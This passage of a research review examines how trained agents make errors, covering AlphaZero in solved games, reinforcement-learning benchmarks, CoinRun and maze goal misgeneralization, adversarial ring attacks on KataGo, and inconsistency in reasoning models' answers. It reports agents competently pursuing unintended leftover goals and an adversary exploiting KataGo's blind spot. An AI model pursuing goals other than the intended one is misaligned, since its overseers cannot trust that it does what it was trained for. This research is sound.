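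A capacity limit is harder to rule out in Connect Four, where 15% of moves were wrong by the strict count even with the solver's labels. The cause could be too small a network, too little training or too low a weight on the extra term, and Kong and colleagues did not vary these separately.

For any finite game, there is a neural network that plays perfectly, because a lookup table with one row per position is a feed-forward network. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* reports building such a network for two chess endgames. The existence of such a network doesn't show what a smaller one would learn by playing.

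Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, where they could check every legal position. The agent learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent, but its value head had a squared error above 3 in about 4% of positions. The largest possible squared error is 4, when the network predicts a certain loss in a won position or the reverse. Errors above 3 disappeared when they kept the network the same but started training games from random positions, so that every position came up many times. The network had enough capacity to get these positions right, but too few of them had come up in the original training.

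### Why rare positions have larger errors

The tic-tac-toe agent's errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports a similar pattern in larger games and connects it to how board games branch.

When positions were ranked by how often they occurred in AlphaZero's games, the frequency of the position with rank n was roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. The pattern can be explained with a simple model in which every position has b equally likely moves and no two routes lead to the same position. Each position d moves into the game then occurs in one game in b^d. Since there are about b^d positions up to that depth, frequency times rank is roughly constant, which gives α = 1. The real games have more complicated rules and unequal move probabilities, which smooth the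 model's steps between depths into a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot.

Neumann and Gros then compared the value head's estimates for Connect Four with a solver's results. The squared error rose steadily as positions became rarer, and larger networks had smaller errors. Most of the rare positions came late in the game, so the network was least accurate where few moves remained and the solver needed exponentially less time.

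This ordering resembles the quantization model, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 to explain why language models improve predictably with size. In that model a network learns separate tasks one at a time, starting with the most frequent, and a larger network gets further down the list. If each unlearned task adds a fixed loss whenever it comes up, the loss after learning n tasks is proportional to

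Σ_{k>n} k^(−α) ≈ n^(1−α) / (α − 1), for α > 1

so it falls as a power of n. The match with AlphaZero is only partial. Neumann and Gros found a gradual rise in error instead of the sharp step that the model predicts between learned and unlearned tasks. And with exponents of 1 or less, as in most of these games, the sum has no limit unless the list of positions ends. Still, the order of learning matters here, because temperature noise makes no allowance for how often the agent has met a position.

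If the errors were temperature noise, mirroring a position should also change nothing. Grupen and colleagues found that AlphaZero's value estimates differed between positions that were rotations or reflections of one another, although their true values were identical. Adding the most inconsistent mirror images to the training data and changing how the agent chose moves during training together cut the average error on unseen positions from 1.44 to 0.64.

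To look for systematic errors in larger games, researchers made trained agents play the move they gave the lowest probability and collected the resulting endgames. In tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board, they found more than 10,000 positions that all three separately trained networks misjudged. Independent random errors would rarely coincide like this, so the networks share errors that come from the game or the training method. Because the search deliberately sought unfamiliar positions, as have opponents who beat strong Go programs with unusual play, it can't be used to estimate how common these errors are in ordinary games.

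### When a larger network plays worse

Making a network larger does not always fix the errors that matter most. In checkers and in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, Neumann and Gros found that playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell, a pattern they call inverse scaling. Oware agents trained with different settings became stronger still, so the peak was not perfect play.

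In both games captures remove pieces, so most games end in one of relatively few nearly empty positions, which therefore recur often. Three identical seeds, for example, can lie in Oware's twelve pits in only 364 ways. When Oware positions are ranked by frequency, the first hundred or so are all openings, but soon after that over 80% are endgames. The value error of most networks jumped at this point in the ranking, by up to a factor of ten. The largest networks had no such jump and predicted endgames better than the smaller ones, but they predicted openings worse.

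This tradeoff is bad for the agent because a search can often play out a nearly empty board to the end with little help from the network, but it depends on the network's estimates in an opening.

The largest Oware network's error on openings fell early in training and rose again later, while its error on endgames kept falling. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that the true results of openings shift as both players improve, while the results of endgames stay fixed, so a large network retains the endgames instead of the openings. Removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem, which suggests that the distinction between early and late positions does not exactly match what the network learns or forgets.

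### Nim and a rule that networks struggle to learn

Frequency and coverage do not explain every failure. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim, where players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap and whoever takes the last counter wins. Perfect play follows a short rule based on the nim-sum, which is the total when the heap sizes are written in binary and added without carrying. If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the winning moves are those that make it zero.

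Each digit of the nim-sum records whether an odd or even number of heaps has a 1 in that place. Such a parity is hard for a neural network to learn because, if one heap is hidden, the others generally provide no information about who is winning, whereas a chess position with one corner covered still gives a fair idea of who is ahead.

With five heaps, holding 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters at the start, the value head predicted the winner correctly in 90% of positions. Its accuracy fell to just over 60% with six heaps and about 50%, or chance level, with seven. In the seven-heap game, the move the policy head ranked highest was correct hardly more often than a random one. Still, the seven-heap agent's rating against its own earlier versions rose for roughly 420 rounds of training before leveling off, so it could improve against them without having learned the rule.

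Two controls suggest that the network was the source of the difficulty. When Zhou and Riis replaced it with lookup tables in the five-heap game, about 80% of the preferred moves were right, roughly twice the network's rate, although the value estimates did not improve. They also tried a variant of Nim in which each player owned certain heaps, which made taking one counter at a time the best strategy. The network learned this within ten rounds. The evidence covers only one recurrent architecture, which processes the heaps in order even though their order is irrelevant, and Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not search all the alternatives.

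### Separating the network's errors from those left after search

Neumann and Gros found that the value head, measured on its own, made its largest errors late in the game. This is compatible with Kong and colleagues' finding that AlphaZero's Chomp moves became reliably correct late in the game, because the program chose those moves after searching.

Near the end of a game, a simulation often reaches a finished position and returns the true result, so the search no longer needs the network's estimates. With five squares left on a Chomp board, the game can finish in at most 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and the 800 simulations that Kong and colleagues allowed per move can cover them all. The first move of the 10×11 game has 110 choices, with up to 109 replies to each. The search can examine only a small fraction of even these two-move sequences, so its choice depends heavily on the network.

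A wrong value estimate does not always lead to a wrong move. If the value head underestimates the result of every move by 0.5, the moves still rank in the same order. In tic-tac-toe, Grupen and colleagues found positions where the policy head picked the winning move although the value head predicted a loss. They say that search masks such errors, since an agent can play optimally despite them.

Zhou and Riis give an example from Nim in which search corrected a network's mistake only after many simulations. In a six-heap position with 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10 counters, the only winning move is to take the whole heap of ten. The four moves that the policy head ranked highest were all losing. The winning move received 0.29% of the visits after 1,024 simulations, 54% after 65,536, and 99% after about 4.2 million.

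In a five-heap position with 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters, search did not correct the policy head's error. The winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, but the policy head gave 97.4% of its probability to taking eight, which loses. The published percentages imply that the search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million. The value head correctly rated the position after taking eight as very bad, so it did not cause that preference. But if it had rated the position after the winning move as a win, a single visit would have given that move a far higher q than the other moves. Errors in both heads therefore almost certainly kept the search from identifying the winning move.

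Neumann and Gros argue that the value head largely determines how AlphaZero plays, because the influence of the policy head's priors vanishes as the search grows. That is true in the limit, but in this position the priors still had influence after 4.2 million simulations.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modeled on AlphaZero, also makes both kinds of error. In one position that Zhou and Riis examined, White can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. The policy head gave the sacrifice a probability of 16% and a different move 61%, but the search switched to the sacrifice after 11 positions and found the mate after 15. In another position, from a game against Stockfish, White had a forced mate in five. The policy head ranked the correct first move second, at 16.5%, and the program had not found the mate after searching more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis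 say the kind of search used in conventional chess programs would typically find it almost immediately.

Zhou and Riis chose these positions to illustrate weaknesses, so the positions show that such errors exist but not how common they are. Researchers can measure the error rate in positions with few pieces by using an endgame tablebase, which gives the correct result for each one. To separate the two sources of error, they could score the move the policy head rates highest and the moves the program plays after different amounts of search.

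Neumann and Gros measured the quality of moves after search in Connect Four, with 300 simulations per move. They counted a move as optimal if it kept a win, or kept a draw when no win was available, and ignored positions where every move lost. They varied the temperature T, which controls how often the program plays the move its search visited most. The probability of an optimal move was constant up to about T = 0.5 and fell above that.

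Suppose two moves have 225 and 75 of the 300 visits. The program picks the less-visited one 25% of the time at T = 1, 10% at T = 0.5 and 1.2% at T = 0.25. If the mistakes remaining at T = 0.5 came mostly from close calls like this, where the most-visited move was right, accuracy would have kept improving as T fell further, but it did not. Either the visit counts were usually more lopsided, or improvements in some positions canceled out losses in others where the most-visited move was wrong. In both cases, the mistakes that remain near T = 0 are systematic, because the search gives the most visits to a wrong move.

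### Mistakes of equal and unequal cost

In Nim and Chomp every mistake turns a win into a loss. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, every mistake has a value gap of 2. These games cannot show whether an agent avoids costly mistakes more than cheap ones, but they offer a clean test of whether one β fits every position. With w winning moves and l losing moves, temperature noise gives a probability of choosing correctly of

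w / (w + l e^(−2β))

The starting position in five-heap Nim has 25 legal moves. Only one wins, and the policy head gave it a probability of 97.9%, which corresponds to β ≈ 3.5. The position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters has 23 legal moves, again with only one that wins, so the same β predicts a probability of 98%. The policy head gave that move at most 0.2%. The stakes and the number of options are almost identical in the two positions, so the network's competence depends on the position, and search did not change this.

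Chomp offers a similar comparison, with a separate agent for each board size. A 10×10 board has 100 possible first moves and a 10×11 board has 110, but each has only one winning first move. The 10×10 agent found it in the sample game, while the 10×11 agent never found it in 60 games. This compares what two agents learned, rather than how one agent plays in two states.

Mistakes in Connect Four vary in size, but a match rate counts them all equally. Kong and colleagues published one game in full, with the solver's score for each move, which makes it possible to measure each mistake. The agent played its preferred move throughout. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the best score available on any turn is the previous move's score with the sign reversed. The value gap is this best score minus the score of the chosen move.

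The solver marked eight of the 39 moves as mistakes, two with a score gap of 1, five with a gap of 2 and one with a gap of 3. Three only made a loss faster or a win slower, which did not reduce the reward used to train the agent. The other five changed the result. The opening move was the worst, since it turned a won position into a lost one, and the remaining four each turned a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. All five were the agent's preferred moves, so they fail the modal-action test and cannot come from temperature noise on the trained reward.

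Even so, one game cannot show whether large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The agent may have had few chances to make small ones, and the published game lists scores only for the moves it played. The solver can score every legal column in every position. Those scores, together with the visit counts from the search, would be enough to plot how often the agent chooses a wrong move against how much that move worsens its score.

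## Reinforcement-learning agents across different and altered environments

Researchers can use a solved board game to study how an agent errs at one task. To study errors more broadly, they can train the same algorithm on many tasks with known optimal policies, or train an agent once and then change its environment.

### Which tasks training solves

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, built BRIDGE, a set of 155 tasks made up of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and episodes last at most 200 steps. A program could therefore list every state (tens of millions in the largest tasks) and work out the optimal policy.

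They then trained two standard algorithms on each task for five million steps. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly, found an optimal policy in 95 tasks. A deep Q-network (DQN), which learns estimates of action values, did so in 117 tasks.

To explain the difference between solved and unsolved tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues looked at how well a random player would do. The random policy gives every action the same probability in every state. Its Q-function is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing at random from then on:

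Q_rand(s,a) = R(s,a) + (1/A) Σ_b Q_rand(s′,b)

A is the number of actions. The formula for Q\* is the same, except that it takes the maximum over b instead of the average. In 104 of the 155 tasks, always taking the action with the highest Q_rand is optimal, even though a random player wastes most of its opportunities. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks (77%) and only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

### The effective horizon

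This led Laidlaw and colleagues to a very simple learning algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which fixes the agent's actions one at a time:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that start with the actions already fixed, continue with the sequence, and finish with random actions.
3. Average the total reward for each sequence, and fix the first action of the best one.
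4. Move on one step and repeat until the episode is complete.

For an episode of T steps, there are T rounds, each with Aᵏ sequences, m episodes per sequence and T steps per episode. The total is T²Aᵏm steps, or T² × A^(k + log_A m). For each k, let m be the smallest number of episodes that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. The effective horizon, H, is the lowest value of k + log_A m over all k. Adding one to H multiplies the number of steps needed to learn by A.

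The effective horizon, H, can be far shorter than the episode. In the first 50 steps of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, H is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula for tasks of that length gives about 10²⁵ steps.

Across the tasks that PPO solved, the training time predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual training time. For DQN, the correlation was 0.74. For comparison, the two algorithms' training times had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. A cutoff on the predicted time correctly classified 86% of tasks as solved or unsolved by PPO.

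Because BRIDGE tasks have no randomness, an agent could solve one by memorizing a sequence of moves. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, removed that possibility by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the altered tasks, acting greedily on Q_rand still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. They also replaced GORP with a version that trains a neural network on the results of random play. This version solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed.

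### Equal value gaps with different outcomes

Suppose an episode has six moves, with four possible actions at each. On the first move, going left earns 4 points whatever the agent does afterwards. Going right earns 10 points, but only if the next five moves are all correct. The other two actions earn nothing. Going right has the highest Q\*, at 10, and going left has a Q\* of 4, so the value gap for going left is 6.

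After going right, a random player gets all five moves correct one time in 1,024, so Q_rand is about 0.01 for right and 4 for left. GORP has to try all 4,096 sequences of six moves, so H is 6. If it looked only five moves ahead, the last random move would reduce the best sequence's average to 2.5, which is less than the 4 for going left.

If one rule changes so that going right earns 10 points whatever happens next, the value gap on the first move is still 6, but H falls to 1 and GORP needs 144 steps instead of about 147,000. Temperature noise with β = 1 predicts that an agent will go left about once in 400 episodes in both versions. But an agent that learns from its own mostly random exploration will quickly learn to go right in the changed version, while in the original it may settle on going left every time because most of its experience favors that.

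In real tasks, reward shaping can change how hard a task is to learn without changing the value gaps between actions. A designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, with zero at the end of the episode, and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. From any state s to the end of the episode, the added terms sum to −Φ(s), so the values of all actions in that state shift equally and the gaps stay the same. If errors come from temperature noise, error rates should therefore be the same with or without shaping.

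Laidlaw and colleagues trained PPO and DQN on 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with shaped rewards. Shaping changed training time, and the effective horizon partly predicted the changes, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure that excludes rewards beyond a fixed number of steps had a weaker correlation for PPO (0.20) but a stronger one for DQN (0.70).

These results show that whether training succeeds depends on features of the task that value gaps don't capture. They are less informative about the mistakes a trained agent makes, because BRIDGE records only whether a training run reached an optimal policy. It counts an agent that falls one point short the same as one that learned nothing, and it doesn't record the states where the agent went wrong.

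### Goals left over from earlier training

Changing the environment after training can show what an agent has learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train agents to find an object in 8 × 8 mazes, which the agents saw as images. The object had one of three colors and one of four shapes. Agents gained 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on a single object, while others trained on one object for three million steps and then on another for three million more.

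Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colors and shapes that never appeared as goals, and ran 100 episodes per pair. They tested 298 agents, 190 of which had trained with an unrewarded second object in at least some mazes.

The agents' choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modeled choices between two objects as temperature noise, treating the scores as the objects' values. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. The predicted choice rates were off by about 9 percentage points on average.

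That accuracy doesn't show that the agents chose at random, as temperature noise assumes they do. Because the mazes varied, an agent that always went to the nearer of two equally attractive objects would also choose each about half the time. Running the same maze repeatedly would distinguish random choice from a fixed rule like this one. The scores were also derived from the choices, whereas a test of temperature noise on the trained reward would use values fixed in advance.

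The scores often did not match the latest reward. Agents trained on one object and then another still tended to pursue the first object's color and shape, even when the second object had neither. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the new feature less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a small model of training. In its simplest form, an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape, and training raises both equally until the object reaches a target value, say 1. Training on a red diamond from zero makes red and diamond worth 0.5 each. A red cross then starts at 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.5, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 0.75 and cross at 0.25, while an agent trained only on the red cross would value cross at 0.5. Diamond stays at 0.5 because the second stage of training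 included no diamonds. The red diamond, the old goal, is now worth 1.25 and the red cross, the new goal, is worth 1, so this simplified agent would choose the old goal 56% of the time.

The full model lets features differ in how fast the agent learns them and lets training on one feature affect another. Shapes generally had more influence than colors, and crosses had the most. The model's average prediction error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.151. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, and treating all outcomes as equally likely gave 0.368. Ignoring the order of the stages raised the error only to 0.153, so the order had only a small effect overall.

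The agents reached particular objects in new mazes and chose consistently, which suggests that they had kept both their navigation skill and an older goal. An observer who knew only the second reward would count a trip to the first object as a mistake. Episodes in which an agent reached neither object are harder to interpret, because the agent may have been unable to find its way or not inclined to pursue either one. Putting a familiar goal in the same maze would help to distinguish these explanations. The evidence comes from one network design and one type of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals.

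### CoinRun and success at the wrong task

The best-known case of an agent skillfully pursuing the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which reaching a coin ends the level and earns the reward. In the version Langosco and colleagues used in 2021, the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When they placed it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies.

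The reward alone doesn't distinguish this agent from one that falls into the first pit, because neither gets the coin. The researcher also has to record how often the agent reaches the end of the level. If it still gets there about as often as before, it has kept its skill and, like the agent in the cheese maze, has little regret under a different goal. Levels where the coin is on the way to the end don't distinguish the two goals, because an agent with either goal would collect the coin.

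Low regret under an alternative goal is not enough to show that the agent pursues that goal, because a goal chosen after seeing the behavior can fit any behavior. A more demanding test is to choose the goal first and then use it to predict the agent's actions in environments that were not used to choose it. The maze experiment does this with its held-out pairs.

### Atari games made easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made Atari games easier so that a drop in score could not be explained by the game becoming harder. They changed the games with HackAtari, which overwrites values in a game's memory. The first version, described in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations on 16 games, and the later one has more than 224 on over 33 games.

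In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball, so an agent can return the ball by watching that paddle instead of the ball. In one variation, the opponent stands still while the ball moves toward the agent. The ball behaves as before, so the agent should still move to meet it, and an agent with temperature noise on Q\* should miss no more often. But agents trained on the ordinary game did much worse when the opponent's behavior changed or the opponent was hidden. Maps of the image regions that influenced the network did not reveal the problem, because they had highlighted the ball and both paddles.

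Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent, most of them trained on 200 million frames of the original game. They also tested more than 120 people, each assigned to one of 15 games. Each person practiced the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. People's scores rose from the original to the variation on 13 of the 15 games, while the agents' scores fell on most of them. IMPALA, the strongest standard agent, lost more than half its score on 10 games, and the other standard agents generally lost more.

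IMPALA's average score over a wider set of variations was still above the expert human score. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw images were largely unaffected by changes of color but did badly when the gameplay changed. These agents did not have to recognize objects, so their problem lay in how they responded to them.

*HackAtari* equates shortcut learning in reinforcement learning with goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal. The two are worth separating, because a shortcut concerns the information an agent acts on, while a goal concerns the outcome it works toward. The Pong agent may still have been trying to return the ball while using a clue that no longer worked, whereas the CoinRun agent efficiently achieved an unintended outcome. Changing one clue at a time while keeping the best action the same can reveal a shortcut, but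 revealing an unintended goal requires an environment where that goal and the intended one call for different actions.

Scores don't always show which of these has happened. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by rescuing a young kangaroo, collecting fruit and punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues report that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue, and regard this as a mismatch with human goals. But fighting earns points, so it may be a good strategy under the training reward. If a variation removes the monkeys and the score falls, the agent may have become worse at navigating, or it may only have lost the points it earned from fighting. Tracking its route to the young kangaroo would help distinguish these explanations.

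### Ring-shaped groups in Go

KataGo is an open-source Go program that was trained with a method similar to AlphaZero's and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used the copy's network to predict KataGo's replies, but could not see the network's weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

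The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then capture the whole ring. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play at a superhuman level. With ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it didn't beat KataGo by being a better Go player overall.

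KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Skillful pursuit of some goal other than winning would not explain why its value estimates were so wrong. The same network still played superhuman Go in ordinary games, so it had not lost its general skill. The errors were confined to a particular kind of position, so this is a case of state-dependent competence.

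To locate the problem, Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's internal activity was similar for both up to its 25th layer, then diverged sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. This suggests those channels are involved in misjudging rings, although it doesn't fully explain the mistake.

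Temperature noise cannot account for these losses, because it makes worse mistakes less likely. Letting the ring be captured turns a winning game into a losing one, and no mistake in Go is worse than that, yet KataGo did it in nearly every game against one opponent.

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. It soon became almost immune to the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further until it could beat KataGo again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and two other defenses. In one of these defenses, KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other over nine rounds.

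| KataGo network | Attack | Simulations per move by KataGo | Games the attack won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, no defense | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring attack after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | New version of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, further positions added | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
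| After nine rounds against adversaries | Final adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

In the nine-round experiment, KataGo usually learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time. The next adversary made the ring a different size or put different stones inside it. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had evidently learned to defend against particular rings without learning a rule that covered them all.

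For the other defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of network for processing images. Ring attacks beat that program too, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause. The researchers suspect self-play, because an agent that only plays against copies of itself may never meet an opponent that tests how it judges rings.

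Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games by getting the network to give away two stones for no benefit, although this attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

### Are altered tests fair?

One objection to these experiments is that an agent shouldn't be faulted for failing at something it had no chance to learn. Nothing in ordinary Pong rewards an agent for watching the ball instead of the opponent. If both clues always work, choosing one is not a mistake by the standard of the training reward. The altered game shows which clue the agent used, but not that it learned badly from the information it had.

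The comparison with people adds to this concern, because people came to the games with a lifetime of experience of moving objects, while the agents had to learn everything from one game. Participants also played the variation after the original, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. People do not always cope with changes, and their scores fell noticeably when Ms. Pac-Man had a new maze. Practice could exaggerate the difference between people and agents, but it would not explain why the agents got worse at games that had become easier.

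Blüml and colleagues selected the 15 games for the human study partly because most agents did worse on those variations. The results show that easy changes can cause large failures, but not how often a randomly chosen change would. The wider test of about 30 variations on 17 games is better evidence that the problem is common, and every kind of agent did worse there as well. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, which makes the size of a drop hard to interpret.

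The Go attacks, like the search for misjudged tic-tac-toe positions, can't measure how often errors occur in normal play. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited the weakness in the years that players had been using KataGo. But the positions are legal, and a person can set them up without a computer. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in over 90% of their games.

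An earlier adversary strengthens the objection. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too soon. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo got no credit for territory where the adversary had left stray stones. Human players would normally agree to remove stones that could not survive. KataGo had trained under the computer rules, so passing was a real mistake for its reward, but the mistake is little evidence about KataGo's skill at Go as people play it. A rule against passing early stopped this adversary completely, but the ring attack worked with or without the rule.

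The weight an altered test deserves therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. To estimate how often an agent errs in normal use, the researcher should sample the situations it normally meets, as the solved-game studies did when they scored full games. But sampling those situations may not help explain why the agent acts as it does. In ordinary Pong, an agent that follows the opponent's paddle and one that follows the ball can make exactly the same moves, so a researcher can't tell them apart by watching them play.

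## Repeated sampling of language models: consistent and inconsistent errors

A language model normally picks each token at random from its output distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question. This makes it easy to check whether a mistake recurs by asking the question again. If the answers vary, at least part of the error comes from chance or from something that changed between attempts.

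### Bias and variance

Statisticians split the average squared error of a series of guesses into two parts. The squared bias is the squared error of the average guess, and the variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from that average. The same split works for multiple-choice questions if each answer is written as a row of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If there are four options and A is right, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared distance from the target is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

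Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model chooses A on 40% of attempts and B, C and D on 20% each. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so the squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, so the average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The variance is the difference, 1.2 − 0.48 = 0.72. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the average error, here 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.6.

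| Answers over many attempts (A is right) | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 40%; B, C and D 20% each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| A 40%, B 60% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| B 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

The first two models are right equally often, but only the first would pass the modal-action test. The last model is almost perfect and has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure describes the make-up of the error and does not depend on its size. When a question has only two possible answers, error-incoherence is the chance that a mistake would not recur if the model tried the question again.

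### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured error-incoherence in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an openly available family. These models were current in mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about how an AI system would behave, such as whether it would accept changes to its training objective.

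Each multiple-choice question got 30 attempts, made up of three samples for each of ten prompts with different worked examples. The commercial models gave a probability for every option, so they could express doubt. For these answers, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the split based on KL divergence. The error of an attempt is −log f(right option), where f is the distribution the model gave. The average distribution, f̄, comes from averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling:

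f̄(c) ∝ exp(average of log f(c))

The bias term is −log f̄(right option), and the variance is the average of KL(f̄‖f). Suppose a question has two options, and the model assigns the right one a probability of 0.9 on one attempt and 0.1 on the next. Then f̄ is 0.5 for each option, the bias term is 0.69, the average error is 1.20, and error-incoherence is 0.42. If the model had assigned the right option 0.5 both times, error-incoherence would be zero, so this version counts consistent uncertainty as bias.

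The choice of formula affects the numbers considerably. Suppose a model names a single option each time, is right half the time, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its error-incoherence is 0.5 in the squared version and about 0.95 in the KL version, with the small correction that Hägele and colleagues used to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. They report the same overall patterns with each formula, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute levels.

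For the software tasks, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed and measured its squared distance from passing them all.

Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how much the model wrote, or how many actions it took, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. It rose with length in every setting where they could measure it, but at different rates for different models. On SWE-bench, for example, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. Some of the safety questions had open-ended answers with no defined target, so for those the researchers measured only the variation in answers, which also increased with length.

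Questions that need long reasoning also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question by their median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence despite similar accuracy, so difficulty can't fully explain why incoherence rises with reasoning length.

This comparison still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because the researchers did not choose which attempts would be long. A model may write more when an early step leaves it likely to give either of two answers. When Hägele and colleagues controlled the length by giving models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is therefore a sign of inconsistent errors, but increasing the reasoning budget does not seem to cause them.

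### Mixed results for model size

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, which they judged by the reasoning length of the largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error-incoherence fell with model size on the easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

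They also trained small networks on a task with a known optimum. The task was to reach the lowest point, b, of a valley described by

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where x is the current position and the matrix A makes the valley 50 times more sharply curved in some directions than in others. A hand-written program produced training examples by repeatedly moving downhill in steps of fixed length. The network learned to read a position as a string of digits and write the next step. In testing, it followed its own steps, so an error at one point changed every later position.

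Larger networks ended closer to the minimum. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so the remaining error was more inconsistent. Error-incoherence also rose during each run, though in small networks it leveled off once they stopped making progress. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. But every network learned by imitating one program with one objective, so the experiment had no competing goal that a more capable network might have adopted.

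### Averaging several answers

If attempts are independent, averaging E of them divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by sampling 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and combining them in groups of up to 32. For the model that answers A 40% of the time and the other options 20% each, averaging 32 answers reduces the variance from 0.72 to 0.0225 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.04. A usually has the most weight in the average, so choosing the option with the most weight would be right much more often than a single answer.

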